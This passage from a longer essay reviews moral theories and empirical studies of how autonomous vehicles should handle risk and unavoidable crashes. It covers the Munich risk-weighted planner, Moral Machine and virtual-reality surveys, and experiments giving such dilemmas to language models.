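Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that designers who accept the lesson of a trolley case face a different problem. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on many unavoidable crashes so that it learns to hit one person instead of five. The other fears that this would make it worse at ordinary driving. Suppose the extra training would save 30 lives a year in unavoidable crashes but cause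 40 more deaths elsewhere. Both programmers should then reject it, even if their car sometimes drives into five people to avoid one. They would be applying the principle of saving the most lives to the design of the whole car.

A rule utilitarian would agree. How often designers face this trade-off depends on how they build the car. Geisslinger's planner uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go and an explicit formula to choose the car's path, so engineers can change the formula without retraining the network. They can't do this if a single network does everything from reading the sensors to steering.

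### A moral or a political question

Himmelreich prefers a political compromise to a moral theory because he doubts that any solution to a trolley case would be widely accepted. Keeling, who warned that a society might agree on an immoral rule, replies that moral arguments can win acceptance too. The case for making theft and murder crimes is partly moral, and most people accept those laws.

Keeling is right that acceptance is not enough. His examples are less helpful, because nearly everyone thinks theft is wrong, but people disagree about whether a car should hit a bystander or endanger its passenger. He concedes that the problem is partly one of social choice, so the two positions are close. Moral argument can rule out some policies and support others, but a political process still has to choose among those that remain.

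### What risk does to each theory

Keeling quotes Nyholm and Smids's claim that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. He answers that trolley cases help determine how good or bad each outcome is, which we need to know before calculating expected value, and that a decision rule can then weigh the outcomes by their probabilities.

That answer works well for a utilitarian, but it is incomplete if imposing a risk can wrong a person who escapes unhurt. A cyclist can complain about a car that passes 20 centimetres away, and cases with certain deaths don't show how much room the car should have left her. Ordinary driving also raises policy problems that are not visible in single cases. Himmelreich notes that damages in American law depend partly on a victim's lost income. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its liability constant would therefore have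 an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

Utilitarians can use the same expected-harm formula for probabilities of injury, because it already multiplies each harm by its probability. But a car that only minimised harm would never set out on an ordinary journey, so its designers must also count the benefits of travel and decide how much extra risk an earlier arrival is worth.

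A strict duty not to kill faces a harder problem, because every journey carries some chance of killing an innocent person. If the duty forbids any such chance, it forbids driving. It could instead forbid only chances above a threshold, but somebody would have to set that threshold because Kant's principles do not specify one.

Even if people agreed on a limit, each journey could fall within it while the policy for the whole fleet exceeded it. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone per journey, and a company's cars have a chance of one in two million. Every journey is permissible. But over ten million journeys the fleet will cause five deaths on average, and the chance that it kills at least one person is over 99 per cent. A manufacturer chooses a policy for the whole fleet, and that policy's chance of killing someone is far above one in a million.

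Other Kantian ideas are easier to apply to probabilities of injury. A car that passes a cyclist does not use the cyclist as a means, however small the gap. Wright's view that law must define people's rights also suits the problem, since legislatures already limit risk through speed limits and rules about safe distances.

Whether contractualists judge complaints by prior risk or by actual harm matters even more on ordinary journeys than in crashes. Suppose a higher speed limit would save each of a million residents five minutes a day, about 30 hours a year, but kill one more of them each year. Beforehand, each resident gains 30 hours in exchange for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which most would probably accept. Afterwards, one person has lost a life, and nobody else's 30 hours compares with that. Scanlon does not let the others add their hours together, so judging by actual harm would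 rule out the higher limit. The same reasoning would rule out the present limit and every lower one until cars hardly moved.

Judging by prior risk avoids that result, but it gives less weight to a death merely because nobody yet knows who will die, which some contractualists will find hard to accept. It also does not justify every change that improves the average outcome. If all the extra risk fell on 100,000 residents who never rode in cars, each would face a risk of one in 100,000 and save no time, so they could reasonably object in advance.

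### The Munich planner

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich puts several of these ideas into one program. It works as follows:

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds. It repeats the whole procedure ten times a second.
2. A neural network predicts where each other road user will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the likeliest path. From this the planner calculates the probability *p* that the car and that road user will occupy the same space.
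3. It multiplies *p* by the estimated harm *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, to get a risk *R*. It keeps the highest value of *R* that each person would face during the two seconds.
4. It sets aside trajectories that are physically impossible, lead to a predicted collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk, *R*_max. It returns to them only if no others remain.
5. It chooses the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost, counting risk, comfort and progress. If every trajectory exceeds *R*_max, it counts only risk.

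With *n* road users, the risk part of the cost is

*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − (*w*_B / *n*) *J*_R

where each *w* is a weight and the terms are:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *J*_B | sum of all *R*ᵢ, divided by *n* | Lower the total risk |
| *J*_E | average difference between *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ over all pairs | Spread risk equally |
| *J*_M | (largest *H*ᵢ)^γ | Protect whoever could be hurt worst |
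| *J*_R | sum of *r*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ | Discount risks that people are responsible for |

The third term, *J*_M, is harsher than Leben's maximin because it ignores probability altogether, whereas Leben compares people's chances of survival. It may therefore make the car avoid a very unlikely severe collision by choosing a likely one that is slightly less severe. The exponent γ only keeps the term on a scale similar to the others.

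The planner calculates the responsibility term by working out where each person could legally go. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner assigns the person some responsibility for it. It also assigns a little responsibility to motor vehicles, however they behave, because their mass endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software cannot judge responsibility fully. For example, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

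Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous. He took the weights from an online survey of 247 people, who on average gave 53 per cent of the weight to total risk, 35 per cent to the worst harm and 12 per cent to equality. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, measured on the planner's scale.

| What the planner minimised | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to others | Of which, to pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
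|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by more than half and raised harm to the car's occupants by about 6 per cent. This is good evidence that accepting slightly more harm to passengers can greatly benefit people outside the car. But minimising total risk alone protected pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users almost as well, and everyone else slightly better. Minimising only the worst possible harm led to nearly as much harm as ignoring risk. The simulated road users did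 not react to the car and there were few crashes, so small differences in the table mean little.

The cap on acceptable risk made more difference than adding fairness terms. The combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with *R*_max at one in 100,000. A stricter cap of one in a million raised it to 12.73, perhaps because the simulated vehicles would not brake for a car that slowed down. In another test, the cap determined whether the car overtook a slow scooter, even though the planner had no rule about overtaking. Without a cap, the car overtook despite heavy oncoming traffic, and with a cap of one in ten million it stayed behind.

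### Do the weights settle conflicts of duty?

Kantian procedures had no rule for which duty takes priority when duties conflict. The planner always reaches an answer, and its weights can be inspected. To apply it to the RISK version, we assume that whoever is in the car's path is certain to be hit, that harm is the chance of dying, that γ is 1, and that nobody is responsible for the danger. If we leave the remote risks out of the worst-harm term, the survey's weights give costs of about 0.46 for going straight, 0.34 for left and 0.39 for right, so the car goes left. It would go straight if the worst-harm term had more than about 70 per cent of the weight and the other two terms kept their proportions.

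These weights allow trade-offs instead of setting strict priorities, so a large enough reduction in total risk can outweigh any inequality. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights and the cap should come from a social consensus, and they used equal weights in their 2022 tests only as an example. The survey did not produce a consensus, because participants' answers varied widely, and Geisslinger calls their average a compromise.

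The formula also involves less visible choices about how to scale its terms. Doubling the scale of one term has the same effect as doubling its weight, so equal weights are not neutral. The planner divides total risk by the number of road users it detects, to stop crowded scenes from distorting the balance. Suppose the RISK version had thirty more people on the pavement, where no manoeuvre could touch them. They would lower the average risk but not the worst harm. With the same weights, the car would now go straight, towards the four pedestrians.

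Nobody would defend that change as a moral judgement. A designer could correct it by counting only people who are endangered by at least one manoeuvre, but would have to notice it first. Public debate about the weights alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

The cap is closer to a real priority rule, because whenever some trajectory stays within it, the car may not exceed it to save time or improve comfort. It is also the kind of threshold that a strict duty not to kill seemed to need. But it does not help in the three-way case, where every manoeuvre far exceeds any plausible cap and the weights alone determine the choice.

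### A duty of care to everyone

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer who worked with Ford on the problem, thinks cars should not weigh lives. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic law and court decisions already contain a social contract. Under this contract, drivers owe every other road user a duty of care, which they fulfil by following the traffic laws except when they must break one to avoid a collision. For example, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nobody is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because human drivers do.

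If every car kept this duty, Gerdes says, collisions would happen only when someone else broke theirs or when something went wrong, such as a mechanical failure or a falling tree. If a cyclist suddenly turns in front of the car, the car still owes the cyclist care and must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision, but it may not swerve into a third person. It resolves the conflict with the cyclist, who created it, without comparing how badly the cyclist and the third person would be hurt.

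This has clear advantages. Engineers can turn much of it into requirements about speed and following distance, and people who obey the rules can expect no car to steer into them deliberately. Gerdes also doubts that a car could predict injuries well enough to compare them. Under his approach, the car would brake and go straight if the four pedestrians in the three-way case had stepped out illegally.

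The rule gives less guidance when nobody in danger caused the conflict. Suppose again that the four are crossing on a green light and the car's brakes fail. The car owes care to them, to the lone pedestrian and to its passenger, and cannot fulfil all three obligations. One could extend Gerdes's principle so that a car must bear the harm from its own failure, which would send it into the truck. But the passenger did not cause the failure, and Gerdes calls cars that sacrifice their passengers "unpalatable". Without another rule, his approach reaches the same deadlock as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's autonomy principle.

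It can also be too strict when the cause is clear. If a car could save a careless cyclist's life by scraping the side of a neighbouring car at low speed, the ban on involving third parties would seem to forbid it. Gerdes could reply that reasonable care allows a small risk to the other driver. That is sensible, but the car would still have to compare harms and have some limit on the risk it may impose. Geisslinger raises a related concern that systems based only on responsibility may avoid blame but prevent fewer accidents.

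Gerdes said in 2023 that manufacturers had generally rejected the utilitarian approach and would say they were programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems. One method they had developed, responsibility-sensitive safety, keeps set distances around the car so that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the same rules. It does not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions. Gerdes thought the manufacturers' position was fair, but added that a car will still do something in such a collision and that it is fair for people to ask what it will do.

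## What people prefer and what programs do

Most people surveyed about crashes say that a car should kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they are less keen to buy such a car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found this in six online surveys of American residents, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. The ratings in the table are out of 100.

| Participants | What they considered | Result |
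|---|---|---|
| 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 451 | Killing one passenger or between 1 and 100 pedestrians | Approval of the sacrifice rose from 23% for one pedestrian to about the level of the first survey |
| 259 | Buying a car in which they would ride with a relative | Median likelihood of 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that would sacrifice them |
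| 267 | Dividing 100 points among crash algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | A law enforcing such sacrifices | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without the law |

In the fourth survey, participants also rated a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, and it scored well on all three measures. The two cars differ in the same way as going right and going left in the CERTAIN version, two options that the harm-minimising rule ranks equally. Participants rated both cars highly for morality but preferred to buy the one that swerves into the pedestrian, which corresponds to going left.

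The last two surveys pose a problem for Gogoll and Müller's argument that even selfish people should want a law that makes every car minimise harm. Participants faced the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe, yet most disliked the law proposed to solve it. They may have been thinking only as passengers. The review *Moral Decision Making* describes experiments by Martin and colleagues in which people who saw a crash from both the passenger's and a pedestrian's perspective made utilitarian choices on several tasks. People who saw only the passenger's perspective showed the same conflict as Bonnefon's participants. This gives some support to the contractualist idea that people choose more impartially when they consider every position they might occupy.

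Stated buying intentions are weak evidence of what people will buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes to such a new question might change. Driverless vehicles already operate in some American cities, as *Goodness behind a wheel* notes, and someone who hails a robotaxi does not choose its software. Some of the reluctance may also be about letting a machine decide, whatever rule it follows. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers.

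### The Moral Machine and its critics

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 40 million decisions from a website available in ten languages. Visitors chose between two accidents at a time, which differed in up to nine features, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choices. People strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally. They only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving.

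The weak preference for staying on course is evidence against the idea that most people think steering into someone is far worse than driving straight into someone. The sample is less global than it sounds, because although responses came from 233 countries and territories, only 130 of them supplied 100 or more, according to MIT News.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website forced people to discriminate. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should choose between groups, and gave about half of them the option of treating both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those without that option would save the women, while 97.9 per cent of those with it chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent of those with the option also chose to treat children and elderly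 people equally.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the equal-treatment option did not mention killing and the other two did. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. Awad and colleagues also released unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. On the sliders, these visitors still favoured the young but wanted cars to ignore social status, even though they had favoured people of high status when choosing between accidents. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier answers, which may have influenced where people left them.

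Opinion about age therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask. The preference for saving more people is much steadier. It appeared in both the forced choices and the slider responses, and in Bigman and Gray's first study, equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of people.

### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Surveys give people time to think and do not show them the deaths. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) instead used virtual reality to put 189 people in the driving seat of a car. Participants travelled through fog at 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose between two lanes. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, at most 12 of the 189 participants hit the larger group.

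In another set of trials, the car started on the road and one adult stood on the pavement. Most participants drove onto the pavement to spare a larger group in the road, more consistently when the group had at least three people. These trials are the most relevant to lane-keeping, because sparing the group meant swerving into someone who would otherwise have been safe. Schmidt would forbid that, and Hübner and White would give the person on the pavement special protection. In most of the other trials, the car started in a random lane and the researchers analysed only where it finished, so the results do not show whether people judge swerving differently from staying in lane.

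Participants could also save a group by driving off a cliff. About half consistently did so even for very small groups, and most did so once the group had five or more people. But nobody was risking their own life, and some participants said afterwards that the car seemed too slow to kill anyone. One of them drove into the group expecting to injure people but not kill them. The sample was also young (average age 24) and two-thirds male.

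*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar willingness to sacrifice oneself and to swerve onto a pavement. It is a companion to Faulhaber's study, from the same university, so it adds little independent confirmation.

### What these choices cannot distinguish

The title of Faulhaber's paper overstates the support for utilitarianism. In these experiments, each person the car might hit usually stood to lose the same thing. When losses are equal, leximin, Scanlon's tie-breaker and Wright's fallback all save the larger group, as utilitarianism does. The results count against tossing a coin and against never swerving into anyone, but they do not show that people add up harms as a utilitarian does.

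A better test would resemble the RISK version, where a utilitarian would protect the four and a follower of Leben would protect the one. Geisslinger's survey came closer, since participants gave weight to the worst individual harm as well as to total risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) also studied risk directly, by asking a representative sample of Germans how cars should behave in ordinary traffic. The respondents' preferences differed significantly from a policy of simply avoiding collisions.

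Experts do not all favour saving the larger number either. In *All things equal*, a qualitative study of experts on autonomous vehicles, one participant was reluctant to sacrifice a single person for only a few others and wanted a high threshold for doing so. The participant also thought that passengers accept a responsibility that pedestrians do not.

### The same dilemmas for language models

Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models, partly because carmakers may build such models into driving systems. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models and found that their choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but tended to be more rigid. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models and found relatively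 close agreement with people's preferences among proprietary models and among open-source models with more than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, each of which judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios. Nine numbers describe how strongly a model responds to the nine features, and another nine describe the average human response. The distance *D* between the two profiles shrinks with the number of parameters *S* roughly as

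*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to the human average. Size accounts for only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering are also closer, especially small ones. Nearly all the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

Being closer to the human average does not make a model's judgement better. The human profile includes the preference for high-status people that Moral Machine visitors abandoned when they could set the sliders themselves. A model that favours high-status people less than the human average could reduce its distance from that average by favouring them more. The models' answers may also be unstable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* re-examined Takemoto's first test and found the answers brittle and inconsistent.

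In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tried to give GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, Kantian preferences. They trained one copy to pursue its own payoff in economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and another to balance its payoff against a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then asked both copies and the original model questions from two of Bonnefon's surveys, 200 times each. All three always answered that sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians was moral.

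The self-interested copy rated its likelihood of buying a harm-minimising car at 87.5 out of 100 if the passenger at risk was a coworker, but at only 20 if the passenger was a family member. The Kantian copy treated the two passengers almost alike, with ratings of about 66 and 67.

The original model gave the same moral answer without the extra training, so the result does not show that a Kantian car would minimise harm. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's existing safety training may be responsible for the answer. Their version of universalisability also considers how good the results would be if everyone acted alike, which is closer to rule utilitarianism than to looking for a contradiction.

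### Why preferences cannot choose the procedure

Even a perfect survey of people's preferences would not settle which procedure is right. Faulhaber and colleagues mention the danger of a naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring how machines should behave from how people behave. For example, if most people favored a policy of sparing the rich, a poor pedestrian would still have no reason to accept it.

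Preferences also conflict, so somebody has to decide which ones count. People approve of harm-minimising cars but would rather buy ones that protect their passengers, and they favour the young when studied with one method but equal treatment when studied with another. A designer who follows people's moral judgements instead of their buying preferences is making a moral choice. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method, which some researchers recommend, for combining ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. The experts then have to decide which intuitions to keep, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree.

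Public opinion still matters under each theory. A utilitarian has to count the harm done if buyers reject a policy. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's autonomy principle takes account of informed consent, and the surveys suggest that designers should not assume passengers have consented to being sacrificed.

The contractualist reason is more basic, because a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects. Designers can use surveys to find objections they have overlooked, but an objection does not defeat a principle just because many people share it.

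The typical buyer in Bonnefon's surveys has a fairly weak objection to a harm-minimising rule by Scanlon's standard. They want other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers but want a protective car for themselves, an exemption they would not grant to others. Their choice can also fail the universal-law test. If their purpose is to be safer than under a common harm-minimising rule, it is defeated when everyone buys a protective car, as in Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma. The test therefore gives some guidance about which car to buy, though little about where the car should steer.

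### Three policies in one simulated crash

Programs can show what a theory implies once someone has turned it into code. de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, ran three policies on the same simulated emergency. Two pedestrians step into the road, and an oncoming car blocks the other lane. The program estimates harm from speed changes and vulnerability, as Ethical Valence Theory does. If *h*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected harm to road user *i* from action *a*, the policies work as follows:

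- The utilitarian policy minimises the sum of all *h*ᵢ(*a*).
- The egalitarian policy weights each harm in that sum by a variance, to penalise unequal outcomes.
- The contractarian policy first finds the action that distributes harm most equally. It then reduces the largest individual harm as far as it can without making anyone worse off than under that action.

The contractarian policy draws on Rawls but differs from Leben's algorithm. In the RISK version, if harm means the chance of dying, going left distributes harm most equally, and any other manoeuvre would make somebody worse off. This policy would therefore go left, whereas Leben's would go straight.

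In the simulation, the car hit a pedestrian under all three policies. Each harm in the table is the sum of the expected changes in speed that the program listed for the action it chose.

| Policy | First response | Total expected harm | Largest individual harm | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Brake | 4.96 | 3.90 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | Keep the same speed | 9.49 | 4.38 | 4.0 m/s |
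| Egalitarian | Accelerate | 10.77 | 4.91 | 4.5 m/s |

The utilitarian policy did best even by its rivals' standards, since it had the lowest maximum harm to any individual and the most equal distribution of harm. Oddly, the contractarian policy did not choose the same action, probably because the program carries harms back from later moments in the crash, when each policy makes different choices. The same initial braking and steering had a total expected harm of 4.96 under the utilitarian policy but 10.58 under the contractarian one. The policies therefore used different harm values, so the result is weak evidence about which theory is better.

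The simulation also ignored how many people were in each vehicle and treated pedestrians and car occupants as equally vulnerable at such low speeds. De Moura and colleagues do not recommend any of the policies. They did not include a Kantian policy, but they think future versions need deontological rules, because some actions may be unjustifiable even if they minimise harm.

### "Kant" drives into a wall

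In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) describe a car that is heading for a rigid barrier and can steer into a group of pedestrians instead. They give two algorithms, both of which brake. The one they attribute to Kant never changes the car's intended course, so here it endangers the car's occupants. The one they attribute to Bentham takes the path with the lowest estimated injury cost.

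Pickering and Burnham simulated crashes at three speeds, with zero to four pedestrians and up to two occupants. They gave each crash a harm score based on the number of people hurt and five levels of severity, weighted 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. With one occupant, the scores added up to 1,096 for "Bentham" and 1,406 for "Kant". With two occupants, they added up to 1,531 and 2,150.

"Bentham" was bound to do at least as well, because it minimises the quantity being scored. Cases with no pedestrians account for about nine-tenths of the gap with one occupant and seven-tenths with two. In these cases, "Bentham" steers onto the empty road while "Kant" needlessly hits the barrier, which nothing in Kant's philosophy requires.

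### Training a car on two people's judgements

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a program ethics from human feedback. They wrote 200 crash scenarios in which the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right, and set aside 40 for testing. A codebook gave each scenario a "utilitarian" answer, the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of car behaviours and chose the more ethical one. The researchers trained one network to predict these preferences, then used its predictions as most of the reward for training a second network to choose manoeuvres.

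The trained program agreed with the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Without the human preferences, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent during training, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, 42.5 per cent is very low, because a program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction, and that the program faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it. Their results do not fit this explanation well. A general dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction, but the program swerved right and never left. The utilitarian answer also considered only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to spare them should usually have matched it. A simpler explanation is that the first network overfitted, learning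 quirks in a small set of judgements instead of a general pattern. They also report overfitting, with the predicted reward levelling off while the program's results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse.

Two raters are enough to show that training on human preferences can lead a program away from the rule its designers wrote down, but not to show what people in general prefer. Even if only one person in four favoured self-sacrifice, two people picked at random would both favour it one time in sixteen. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell a common human tendency from a personal one with so few raters. In the much larger samples of Bonnefon and Faulhaber, most people favoured saving the greater number.

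In the Kantian setting, the correct answer was "maintain course" in all 200 scenarios. The program reliably learned to give this answer, but it could have done so without using any information about the road. Mbrice and colleagues accept that this shows only that their training method works, and do not claim that the program learned Kantian reasoning.

### Is "maintain course" Kantian?

"Maintain course" represents Kant's ethics poorly. Neither the universal-law test nor the mere-means principle requires a car to stay in its lane. Schmidt's strict duty not to kill comes closest to requiring this, but it provides no reason for staying on course when the next lane is empty. The rule need not come from Kant, since Davnall derives a similar one from risk alone.

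The Ethical Decision Head contains a more plausible Kantian rule, which is off by default. The rule imposes a large penalty for swerving into pedestrians and none for swerving onto an empty road. In the three-way case, it would forbid going left but allow the car to go straight or hit the truck. Mbrice and colleagues describe the rule as a ban on using pedestrians as instruments, but it applies whether or not hitting a pedestrian is what saves the others. Unlike Lindner and Bentzen's program, none of these three programs checks for that causal link.
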